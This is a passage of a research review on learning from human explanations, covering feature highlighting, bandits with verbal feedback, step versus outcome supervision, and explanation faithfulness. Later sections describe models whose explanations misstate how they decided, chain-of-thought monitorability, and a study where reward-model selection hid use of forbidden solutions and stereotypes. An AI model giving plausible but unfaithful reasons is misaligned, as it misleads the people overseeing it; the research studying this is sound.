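In simulations on six text datasets, highlights helped most when labels were scarce. Generous highlighting, which included less predictive words, sped up learning at first but did some harm once labels were plentiful. Poulis and Dasgupta also asked five people to annotate 50 newsgroup posts. For posts on Middle East politics, a word they had chosen implied the right class with an average probability of 0.98, compared with 0.74 for other words. For posts advertising items for sale, the chosen words were less predictive than the others (0.63 against 0.76), partly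 because some annotators confused these posts with posts about cars or computer graphics.

The relevant features can differ from case to case. A sink helps to identify a bathroom but is little help in identifying a forest. In *Few-Shot Learning with Per-Sample Rich Supervision*, Visotsky, Atzmon and Chechik (2019) let each training image have its own list of relevant features. On photographs of scenes, where the relevant features were objects that annotators had tagged, accuracy with 10 images per class rose from 25% to 33%. It reached 36% when they combined the tags from all images of a class. On bird species, also with 10 samples, accuracy rose from 18% to 26%.

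Visotsky and colleagues also give a bound in which the number of relevant features per image replaces the total number of features. The proof uses a separate copy of the weights for each distinct list of relevant features, but it seems to leave out how much this lengthens the combined weight vector. If all n images have different lists, the vector is √n times as long, which would cancel the 1/√n in the bound, and more labels would no longer improve it. With one list per class, the extra factor is modest, so the theory supports their class-level version better.

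*Machine Learning from Explanations*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a training method that alternates between improving accuracy and matching the model's attention to features marked as important. The paper reports faster convergence on small training sets, including ones with spurious features.

### Learning a model from its own gradients

Gradients can reveal an entire model. For a linear model with 1,000 weights, one gradient reveals every weight, while recovering them from numerical outputs takes 1,000 outputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Its algorithm chooses inputs, requests the gradient at each, and reconstructs the network. The number of queries depends on the size of the network but not on the number of input features. In the paper's experiments, copying a model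 from its gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from its predictions. The paper presents this partly as a warning to companies that want to explain a model while keeping it secret.

The number of gradients needed depends heavily on whether the learner can choose the inputs. Pukdee and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers such a network from exact gradients at random inputs, but it needs at least one input from each of up to 2^m regions, where m is the number of hidden nodes. By their formula, with δ = 0.05 and equally likely regions, that takes about 10,000 gradients for 10 hidden nodes and 18 million for 20. In both results, the gradients come from the model the learner is trying to copy. There is no such model of a physician's judgement, and even if there were, she couldn't report its gradient.

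### Why the results don't cover scores

When a physician states which explanations are acceptable for a scan, the learner can check every model in its class against her statement. If she instead scores one explanation 0.5, the learner learns only the value of the explanation it showed her. To turn scores into a constraint, it would first have to learn which other explanations she would rate highly, which is the problem ExpLearn's bandit algorithm has to solve.

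The two approaches also link explanations to predictions differently. Pukdee and colleagues compute the explanation from the model, so restricting explanations restricts the possible classifiers. ExpLearn selects an explanation as part of its answer, and a high rating for that explanation need not rule out any way of choosing labels. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem also concerns only the accuracy of the final model, whereas regret includes every bad answer the physician sees during learning.

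Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019), in *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, come closest to closing this gap. Their learner recommends a document, and the user scores it and may highlight words that influenced the score. The score is linear in d features, of which only k matter. The learner works only with the features that users have highlighted so far. In round t, it recommends a random document with probability 1/√t, so that it keeps discovering new ones. If each relevant feature has a probability of at least p of appearing in a random document and being highlighted, regret is of order

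k√T + 1/p²,

up to logarithms. It stays close to this if users also highlight a few irrelevant words.

A standard linear bandit, which receives only scores, has regret of order d√T. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, highlighting reduces the main term by a factor of 100. Average regret falls as 1/√T, so once the 1/p² term is small, the learner needs about 1/10,000 as many rounds to reach the same average. If p is 0.01, however, that term is 10,000.

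Oswal and colleagues confirmed the advantage on newsgroup posts, using words that the annotators in Poulis and Dasgupta's study had highlighted. Their algorithm could also handle the full vocabulary of 47,781 words, for which the standard method would have to store and update a table of more than two billion entries.

Users in this setting explain their own scores. They don't judge the learner's reasons for its recommendations, because it gives none. The saving comes from the users' highlights. A bandit that receives only scores but knows that just k features matter can achieve regret of order √(dkT). In the example with 1,000 features, this regret is 10 times lower than the standard bandit's and 10 times higher than that of the bandit with highlights.

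## How much is gained when feedback says which step was wrong?

When an explanation is a chain of steps, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, a person can reject the whole chain or point to the step where it went wrong. Pointing to the step gives the learner more information, but estimates of how much feedback this saves range from an exponential factor to almost nothing, depending on what the learner could have worked out without being shown the step.

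### Comments instead of scores

In Xu and colleagues' model, the learner picks an action in each round and receives a comment in words. Every action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which determines the regret, but the learner never sees it. For the physician, the action is a diagnosis with an explanation, the reward is the score she would have given, and the comment is what she says instead of giving it.

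The learner is looking for the right hypothesis, a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the comments it would attract. Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward of every action.
- The learner has a hypothesis verifier, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that is 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with comment o on action a, and otherwise positive, up to 1.
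- Comments are unbiased. Averaged over the comments that a hypothesis would generate, no other hypothesis has a lower loss than that hypothesis itself.

The verifier can show that a comment contradicts a hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads and is told "match". The verifier rejects 0, because that coin would never land heads, and keeps the other two. A further comment that the coin seems to favour tails would count against 0.5. A verifier that occasionally misreads a comment can still satisfy the last assumption, but one that always misreads the same phrase may not.

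### A solution with five steps

Xu and colleagues measure how hard such a problem is by its transfer eluder dimension. Take two hypotheses, η and η′, and the actions a₁, …, a_n that the learner has tried. The comments have failed to separate the two hypotheses if

Σ_i ( E[ℓ(a_i, O_i, η)] − m_i ) ≤ ε²,

where O_i is a comment on a_i generated under η′, and m_i is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on such comments. A new action is independent of the earlier ones if some pair of hypotheses that the comments failed to separate still disagrees about its reward by more than ε. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. Roughly, it counts how often the learner can try something whose reward the comments so far have left open.

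Their main example is a maths problem whose solution has L steps, with k options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the dimension for four kinds of feedback, and the maximum number of wrong attempts a simple learner would make when k is 10 and L is 5.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps | Most wrong attempts |
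| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether all steps are right | k^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | kL | 50 | 45 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 | 5 |
| The complete correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that knows the first wrong step can keep everything before it and try another option there. It fails at most nine times per step, or 45 times in total. If the person also supplies the right step, each failure settles one step for good. With 20 steps instead of five, the orders are 10²⁰, 200, 20 and 1. (In the printed proofs for the last two rows, the loss is 0 when a hypothesis contradicts the comment. This must be a slip, and the argument works with the loss reversed.)

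The exponential gap exists because the reward is all or nothing. If the person instead scores each attempt by the number of right steps, the learner can change one step at a time, check whether the score changes, and reach the solution within 42 attempts, about as fast as when told the first wrong step. ExpLearn's simulated scores are also graded, so the exponential saving would not carry over to them.

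The example also concerns a single problem that the learner attempts repeatedly. Once a person has demonstrated the complete solution, the learner only has to copy it, so the example doesn't show whether the learner could solve another problem.

More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments are discriminative. Comments are discriminative when hypotheses that assign different rewards to an action also differ measurably in how well they fit the comments on it. In that case, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, which measures how hard it is to learn from rewards.

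The dimension can also overstate how hard a problem is. It can be infinite when the person always names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, even though the learner needs only one comment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension therefore gives no lower bound on regret.

### HELiX

Their algorithm, HELiX, does the following in each round:

1. It discards every hypothesis whose average loss on the comments so far exceeds the lowest average loss by more than a set tolerance.
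2. If some action is the best one under all remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

In the five-step problem with corrections, 1,000 solutions remain after the learner knows the first two steps. Each would earn a reward of 1 if correct, and they have no best action in common, so HELiX tries one of them and receives another correction. The optimism in HELiX's last step is the same principle that CGP-UCB uses. HELiX checks for a common best action because, when a person names the best action outright, the learner might otherwise keep exploring to find out the other rewards.

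The regret of HELiX is at most of order

T^{3/4} (log N)^{1/4} √d,

up to logarithms, where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Average regret falls as T^{−1/4}, so halving it takes 16 times as many comments. If the loss is a squared error of a suitable kind, the bound improves to order √T, and halving takes four times as many.

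The constants are again large. In the five-step problem with corrections, where d is 5 and N is 100,000, the full version of the bound falls below T only after about 370,000 comments. A learner that just applies each correction makes at most five mistakes, but it doesn't handle noisy comments or arbitrary verifiers, which the theorem covers.

Systematic errors add regret in every round, however long the learner runs, as a badly fitting kernel does for ExpLearn. If the verifier's average loss for the true hypothesis can be too high by Δ, the added regret is of order √Δ per round, so Δ = 0.01 adds on the order of 0.1. An error of up to δ in the rewards that the learner derives from hypotheses adds at most 2δ to the regret per round.

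For their experiments, Xu and colleagues built an approximate version using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model proposes three hypotheses that fit the history, each with a suitable action, and then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action has the top score under all three, the program takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis. The regret bound doesn't apply to this program because it has no separate verifier and relies on the model to propose only consistent hypotheses.

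The researchers tested this program, HELiX, on Battleship and Minesweeper, with at most 20 turns per game. It collected more hidden reward than the same model did by writing down one line of reasoning and acting on it. These results appear only as curves. HELiX also used 4.0 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. In ten Battleship games checked by hand, the proposed hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of steps.

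The comments came from the rules of the games, for example "hit" or the number of neighbouring mines. Every program received the same kind of comment, so the experiments test a way of exploring but don't measure how much a learner gains from more detailed comments.

### Comments that describe without correcting

A person can also respond in words without saying what was wrong. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies a teacher who describes what the learner did. If a robot is told to go to the kitchen but walks to the bedroom, the teacher labels its path "go to the bedroom". This label is called a hindsight instruction because it is the instruction the path would have fulfilled. Writing one is much easier than steering the robot along the right path.

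The hidden reward is the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction. Misra and colleagues prove that with K possible responses, every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least

√(KT)/8

with a probability of at least 9%. In their construction there are two instructions, A and B. The teacher describes every response as A or B equally often, except for one response that she describes as A slightly more often. A description of one response reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to try them all. With 100,000 responses, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below 0.01 with 95% confidence until it has had about 15.6 million rounds.

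Feedback in words therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem of too many options. A correction in the five-step problem saves so many attempts because it applies to every solution that shares the corrected step. Similarly, a distinguishing feature prevents mistakes when it separates whole groups of cases.

Misra and colleagues avoid their lower bound by assuming that descriptions of similar responses are related. In their low-rank model, the probability of description x for response y in context s is f(x) · g(y, s), the dot product of two lists of d numbers. The learner knows g, perhaps from a pretrained network, and has to learn f. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates f from past descriptions and adds a bonus for uncertain responses. Its regret grows as √T and depends on d and the complexity of the candidate functions f, but not on the number of responses. LORIL outperformed the baselines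 in a synthetic task and in a task with images and natural-language instructions. The low-rank assumption did not hold in the second task.

### Checking every step or only the answer

Language models often write out a chain of steps before they answer, so their developers face the choice between the two kinds of feedback on a large scale. Outcome supervision rewards only the result, and process supervision rewards each step.

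*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve trained models, describes an early experiment in which Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model to judge candidate solutions to maths problems. Training it on human judgements of every step improved performance by about 8% over training it on final answers. The experiment compared ways to choose among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how much a model that writes solutions would gain from the same labels.

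Step labels also take more work. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a compliance assistant whose legal reasoning has 12 steps, each needing its own label, whereas outcome supervision needs only the final verdict. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) replaced human step labels with model-induced ones, which were percentages rather than verdicts of right or wrong.

By 2025 the case for step labels looked weaker. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cite models that learned directly from outcomes and methods that derive step labels from outcomes automatically. These successes show that feedback on final answers alone can work, but not how much the same models would have gained from human step labels.

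Jia and colleagues then prove that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant steps well enough. Their learner has n recorded solutions and the total reward of each. It fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals. For a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing steps, the error in its estimated total reward is at most of order

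H^{3/2} √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures coverage. For each situation and step, divide how often the new policy takes that step there by how often the recorded solutions do. C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose each step in the recorded solutions to the five-step problem was picked at random from ten options, and the value of a step doesn't depend on earlier ones. The right option appears 10% of the time at each step, so a policy that always picks it has C = 10. Older analyses compared whole solutions, and a fully correct solution appears once in 100,000 random attempts. The same calculation would then use a ratio of 100,000 and require 10,000 times as much data.

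Totals can reveal the value of single steps if the data include enough different combinations of steps. Suppose the learner overrates an option at step 2 by 0.3 and underrates one at step 4 by 0.3. These errors cancel in any solution that contains both options, so the predicted total is still right. But in a solution that contains only one of them, the predicted total differs from the actual one, which reveals the error. The proof shows that the data include enough such solutions when many different beginnings and endings pass through the same intermediate situation.

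Language models may not satisfy this condition. If the situation before each step includes all the text so far, different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and C is as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues point this out for DPO, a method that trains language models on preferences between answers. The polynomial factors can also matter, since the data requirement includes a factor of H³, which is 125 for five steps and a million for 100.

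This result is compatible with the exponential gap for the maths problem. In Jia and colleagues' setting, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If each right step earns a reward, the total is as informative as the score that counted right steps. If only a completely right solution earns a reward, the situation has to include whether all earlier steps were right, and C rises to 100,000.

The two analyses also differ in who chooses the attempts. Suppose a person marks the first wrong step in solutions generated at random beforehand. Only one in 10,000 reaches the last step without an error, and one in 100,000 is completely right, so the marks reveal little about the last step. In Xu and colleagues' example, marking the first wrong step saves so many attempts because the learner uses each mark to choose its next attempt.

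### Getting step rewards out of final answers

A learner that can restart a solution from any point can estimate the value of a step without asking anyone, by completing the solution many times from there and counting how often the answer is right. Jia and colleagues show that it then matters whether the reward is the step's Q-value or its advantage. The Q-value is the success rate after taking the step, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the success rate before the step.

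In a two-step example, option A leads to a position where 60% of continuations succeed, whatever the next step is. Option B leads to a position with ten possible next steps, one of which always succeeds while the others always fail. A model that picks at random succeeds only 10% of the time after B, but the best plan is B followed by the right step. The Q-values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the best plan, so a learner trained on them would choose A. If v is the success rate at the start, the advantages add up to 0.6 − v for A and (0.1 − v) + 0.9 = 1 − v for the best plan. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up the advantages of any policy leads to the right choice, while adding up Q-values can fail.

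### When the learner has to collect its own data

Data that already cover the good solutions make learning much easier. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to find them itself and sees only total rewards. Their algorithm needs on the order of

C_cov · d · H³/ε²

attempts to come within ε of the best policy, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. C_cov, the coverability, is the value that C would have for the most favourable data anyone could have collected.

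A learner that fits step rewards first and explores afterwards, similar to the method for recorded data, can fail completely here. It may settle on a wrong reward estimate that keeps it away from the attempts that would correct that estimate. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating rewards and future values together and favouring optimistic combinations.

They also describe a two-step problem in which answer-only feedback is exponentially worse. The reward is a generalized linear function of d features. A learner that sees each step's reward needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. With d = 20, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the first learner needs 40,000 attempts and the second needs 485 million. A gap like this can arise when changes in the two steps' rewards cancel out, so that nearly every attempt has the same total. The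 upper bound still holds for problems that meet its conditions, but it is of little use when the coverability is exponentially large.

Long chains can also hide the effect of an early step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies when the final result of a long process no longer contains enough information to judge its stages. Suppose each later step has a 20% chance of wiping out the effect of an early choice. After 20 such steps, the effect survives about 1% of the time, and detecting it from final results takes roughly 7,500 times as many observations as checking the choice directly.

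### Learning from worked solutions

A teacher can also show a model complete correct solutions instead of judging the model's own steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares this with showing only the answers. An unknown rule reads a question and adds T tokens one at a time, each 0 or 1, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees random questions with either the answer or the whole chain of thought, then must predict the answers to new questions.

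With whole chains, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on T. It is at most of order

(c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the allowed error rate, δ the failure probability, and c a constant that depends only on the class of possible rules. This requires a class with a finite VC dimension. A bound that Joshi and colleagues proved in 2025 still grew with the logarithm of T. The constant can be large, because the proof only limits it to something exponential in the VC dimension, but for linear rules Hanneke and colleagues get a bound proportional to the VC dimension.

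With answers alone, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T. Hanneke and colleagues show that practically every growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class of rules. Depending on the class, a chain of 100 steps may need as many examples as a single step, or 10 or 100 times as many. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single dimension can identify the classes with slower-than-linear growth and bound their rates.

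The saving is at most linear here because a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit of information. In the five-step maths problem, a verdict of right or wrong on a random first attempt carries only about 0.00018 bits, because the learner can be almost certain the attempt is wrong. Pointing to the first wrong step carries about 0.5 bits.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to rules that choose tokens at random. If m(ε) complete chains are enough for an error of ε, then

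(40M/ε) · (1 + m(ε/24))

answers are enough when the chains have M steps. The proof takes a learner that needs whole chains and runs it on every possible way of filling in the missing steps. It then uses fresh answers to pick a good predictor from the results. With 100 questions and 20 steps each, this takes about 10⁶⁰² runs for each batch of questions. These theorems count examples and ignore computation, so they can greatly understate the practical value of seeing the steps.

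Steps help only if they reveal mistakes that the answers don't. *CoT Information* (2025) replaces the usual 1/ε in the number of examples with 1/I(ε), where I(ε) measures how informative the observed steps and answers are together. Suppose a wrong rule gives a wrong answer to 1% of questions but produces a wrong step or answer in 20%. Ruling it out with 95% probability takes 299 examples if only the answers are shown, and 14 if the steps are shown too. If the rule's steps were wrong only when its answer was wrong, it would take 299 examples either way.

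All these chain-of-thought results measure the learner's error only on its final answers. On the Colors images, a learner that follows the wrong rule still has zero error. A single worked solution could show it which pixels to use, but by this measure the learner would not improve.

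## Does a highly scored explanation describe how the model decided?

Behrens and colleagues count exact explanations among ExpLearn's advantages over LIME, which can only approximate how a finished classifier makes its predictions. ExpLearn has no finished classifier to approximate because it searches for the label and the explanation together, but nothing in that search makes the label depend on the features the explanation names.

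The Colors images provide a counterexample. Suppose the person rewards the corner rule, but the learner looks only at the three top-middle pixels. It answers "positive" if they all differ, and it always highlights the four corners. The two rules agree on every image, so its labels are always right. Its masks are also always correct, so it gets +1 in every round and has zero regret. Yet changing a corner pixel would never change its label, which depends only on whether the top-middle pixels all differ.

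Collecting more scores of the same kind can't reveal this learner's fault. The score f(x, z, y) depends on the image, the explanation and the label, but not on how the learner produced the explanation and label, so two learners with the same outputs get the same scores even if they use different pixels. The fault would show up on an image where the rules disagree, but only as a wrong label, and Colors has no such images.

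The explanations from the learner that Behrens and colleagues tested were probably not faithful either. The learner's RBF kernel weights all 25 pixels equally when it compares images. With a length scale of 1, if two images agree on a pixel, changing it by 1 in one of them multiplies their similarity by 0.61, whether or not the explanation cites that pixel. The label can therefore depend on the whole image even when the explanation highlights only the corners.

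### Building consistency into the kernel

ExpLearn's explanation doesn't describe how the search responds to the scan, so the physician can't learn from it whether the same scan without the streak would get the same diagnosis. The best defence of ExpLearn is that the label and the explanation are its whole output. "Positive, because of the corners" is one answer with one estimated score, so there is no separate decision that the explanation could describe wrongly. That is a fair reply to the comparison with LIME.

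Behrens and colleagues do ask for consistency. If an explanation marks a feature as irrelevant, they write, changing that feature should not change the reward. The reward in their own Colors experiments breaks this condition. A mask with one corner scores +0.5 with the right label, but if another corner changes so that the label becomes wrong, the same pair scores −0.5. They leave special kernels for consistency to future work. One candidate would compare cases only on the cited features:

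k(ξ, ξ′) = k_X(x ∘ z, x′ ∘ z′) · k_Z(z, z′) · k_Y(y, y′),

where x ∘ z sets every uncited feature of x to zero. The estimate for a pair then stays the same when an uncited feature changes. This would repair the Colors case. Once the learner cites the four corners on every image, only the corner pixels can decide between its two labels.

Even if each estimate depends only on the features its explanation cites, the chosen explanation can omit a feature that affected the decision when explanations vary from case to case. Suppose every patient on a ward has a fever. The learner's estimate for "sick, because of the fever" is 0.8 for all of them. Its estimate for "healthy, because the lung is clear" is 1 if the lung is clear and 0 otherwise, and all other pairs rank lower. A patient with a shadow on the lung gets "sick, because of the fever", although the lung settled the diagnosis. The learner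 chooses by comparing the two estimates, so its choice depends on both the fever and the lung.

### Plausible explanations

A person's score for an explanation mostly measures plausibility, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines as how convincing an explanation is or how well it matches human reasoning. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for evaluating explanations, cites earlier work suggesting that using plausibility as the criterion for a good explanation might encourage deception.

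Training can make explanations more plausible without changing much else. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that correlated with the class: a coloured patch, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They trained networks using the outline of each garment as the correct explanation. Methods that push explanations towards the garment increased the share of explanation weight on it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the garment removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less.

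In one setting with patches, a combination of methods improved accuracy and made both the network and its explanations focus more on the garment. But when Dembinsky and colleagues altered pixels in the order of importance given by the explanations, the new explanations matched the network's behaviour less well than the original ones had. They conclude that the explanations had shifted further towards the garment than the network had. The original explanations, which highlighted the patch, could be more faithful because the network did use the patch.

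Language models can also behave like the learner that cites the corners. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, includes models trained to decide by one rule and explain their decisions with another that uses none of the same fields. Such a model might approve a request because of its logging setting but cite the user's access to tools as the reason.

However, explanations can become more faithful without becoming less plausible. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), human raters generally found explanations with improved faithfulness less redundant and more helpful. The paper still concludes that faithfulness and plausibility need not improve together.

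### What people can judge

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affect later ones. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. A change in meaning showed that the later sentence had depended on the removed one. Eighty participants with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each with four sentences, exactly one of which affected the later one.

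Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant reached 48%, and those who took longer did no better. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for text from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for text from Qwen-3.

In a question about a runner's 60-metre sprints, a remark about breaking the problem down affected the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", but the sentence that stated the distance did not. The model could still read the distance in the problem itself, so removing that sentence would change nothing even if the model normally uses both sources. The study shows only that people can't predict what deleting a sentence will do, not that they can't tell why a model gave its answer.

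A good argument can also make a wrong answer look right. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) compares people's and language models' ratings of an answer, from "impossible" to "very likely", with and without a written argument, and finds that arguments sway both.

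People can at least recognise an empty explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), annotators rated whether a text reads as reasoning for a given answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Plausible explanations averaged 4.5 out of 5 and mismatched or empty ones averaged 1.9, though there were only 11 or 12 items per type of text. These ratings don't measure whether the answer is right or how a model reached it.

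Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot bad reasoning behind technical terms that impress a layperson. This expertise helps the doctor reject medically wrong explanations, but not medically sound ones that don't describe how the classifier decided.

### Weighted sums and named concepts

Several kinds of model are designed to tie the prediction to the explanation. Self-explaining neural networks, which Behrens and colleagues consider the closest relatives of ExpLearn, compute the label from a weighted sum of features and show the weights as the explanation. The weighted sum does produce the label, but a network sets the weights for each case using the whole input. On the ward where everyone has a fever, it could give fever a weight of +1 when the lung has a shadow and −1 when it doesn't. The explanation would then cite the fever even though the prediction depended on the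 shadow. Training the network to give similar patients similar weights limits this, but a small shadow may hardly change how similar two patients are.

A concept bottleneck first scores named concepts, such as "shadow on the left lung", and computes the label from those scores alone. A physician can read and correct the scores. However, if scores of 0.91 and 0.92 lead to different labels, the second decimal place can carry information about the streak. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which concept-based models used unintended evidence even though their visible explanations were restricted.

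Models with the same accuracy can also give contradictory explanations. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) constructs a small attention model, of the kind used in image transformers, whose outputs are optimal and identical for many settings of one weight. Its explanation map favours the object on average when that weight is positive, but favours the background when the weight is −1 or below. Training for accuracy alone therefore can't determine which map a user will see.

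*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) responds to this problem with a fixed library of concepts whose contributions add up to the output. Every training run then produces explanations in the same form, which makes them easier to compare, but concepts with the same name may still measure different things in different models.

### Showing the predictor only the cited features

A stricter design has one part of the model select features and a second part predict the label from those features alone. If the first part leaves out the streak, the second part can't use it. But *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of features can itself contain the label.

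One study examines networks that classify graphs, which consist of nodes and links. In its example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the correct label. The first part of the model counts the red and blue nodes, then outputs the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The second part classifies the graph as positive if the explanation is the violet node and negative if it is the green node. The model is always right, but its explanations never include the red and blue nodes it counted to decide.

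Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way, as long as some set of nodes, one per class, appears in every graph. They prove only that such solutions exist, not that training will find them.

The same trick would work on Colors and lower the explanation score only slightly. The first part of the model could decide the label by the top-middle rule, then highlight all four corners for positive images and only three for negative ones. The second part could read the label from the number of highlighted pixels. Three correct corners score 3/√12 = 0.87, so with equal numbers of positive and negative images the model would average 0.93, and a person who rounds her scores might not notice the difference.

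Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately trained three model designs on four datasets to cite irrelevant nodes. The explanations closely matched the planted ones in 11 of 12 cases, and accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with normal training. In another experiment, models learned to give explanations close to those that people consider correct while also relying on other attributes, so a person scoring the explanations would give those models high scores.

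### Tests that alter the input

If an explanation names everything that matters, changing the rest of the input should not change the prediction. Whether a test catches a false explanation depends on which changes it makes. For example, a model's prediction might depend on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, while its explanation names only the green node. Given a graph with six red nodes, four blue nodes and the green node, a common test deletes everything except the green node. Blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones, because none of either remain, so the prediction and explanation stay the same and the model passes.

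Azzolin and colleagues propose a broader test, EST, which keeps the cited part and tries many combinations of the rest. When the violet node and two blue nodes are added back, the prediction flips to blue, so EST rejects the explanation. EST rejected just under half of the explanations planted for these graphs, using 50 alterations per case. A test that replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph rejected at most 3%.

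False explanations also appeared when nobody had deliberately introduced them. The table shows models that Azzolin and colleagues trained normally, but with settings that favoured short explanations.

| Task and model | What the explanations highlighted | Accuracy | Rejected by EST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue nodes, SMGNN | Green and violet nodes | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Handwritten digits, SMGNN | Background pixels | 86.8% | 99.5% |
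| Handwritten digits, GSAT | The digit | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Sentiment of a text, DIR | Punctuation and common words | 82.5% | 49.5% |
| Sentiment of a text, SMGNN | Emotional words | 83.0% | 4.3% |
| Sentiment of a text, GSAT | The entire text | 84.0% | 0.0% |

As the last row shows, an explanation that cites everything always passes EST but is useless to the reader. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the prediction changes only because the partial input looks so unlike the training data.

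*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes training self-interpretable graph neural networks directly for faithfulness, using the consistency of their explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) adds a second channel that extracts readable rules.

Explanations are harder to check for someone who can't alter inputs freely. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses auditors who collect predictions with their explanations and check whether they are consistent with each other. This can take an enormous number of queries when cases have many features. A physician who sees one explanation per patient may therefore have no way to find out that the explanations are made up.

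Changes to the input are harder to interpret with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that answers can vary between runs on the same input. A model may also still predict a text's sentiment after every emotional word is removed. This could mean that an explanation citing those words was false, or that the model guessed once they were missing.

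Another approach is to check whether a model's explanations help to predict what it will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that they do. To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the study replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family gave for the same answer. In all five families tested, the model's own explanations improved predictions more. So these explanations contain some information about the model that gave them, even if they leave out important causes.

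### Rewarding written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning a language model writes before it answers may contain information missing from its final output, such as signs of an intent to misbehave, because training rewards outputs that don't show such signs. Rewarding the reasoning for how it looks could remove that information from the reasoning too.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths problems together with the solutions and an instruction not to use them. A reward model, which scores text in place of a human judge, then picked the best of 16 responses. Compared with a single response, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses stating that the model had used the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the accuracy gain came from better answers in general, since the gap between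 accuracy with and without the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

The second task gives clearer evidence. The model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes. Picking the highest-scored of 16 responses increased the profession's effect on stereotyped answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but mentions of the profession's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The reward model received only the text, as a human judge would, so it could not detect whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

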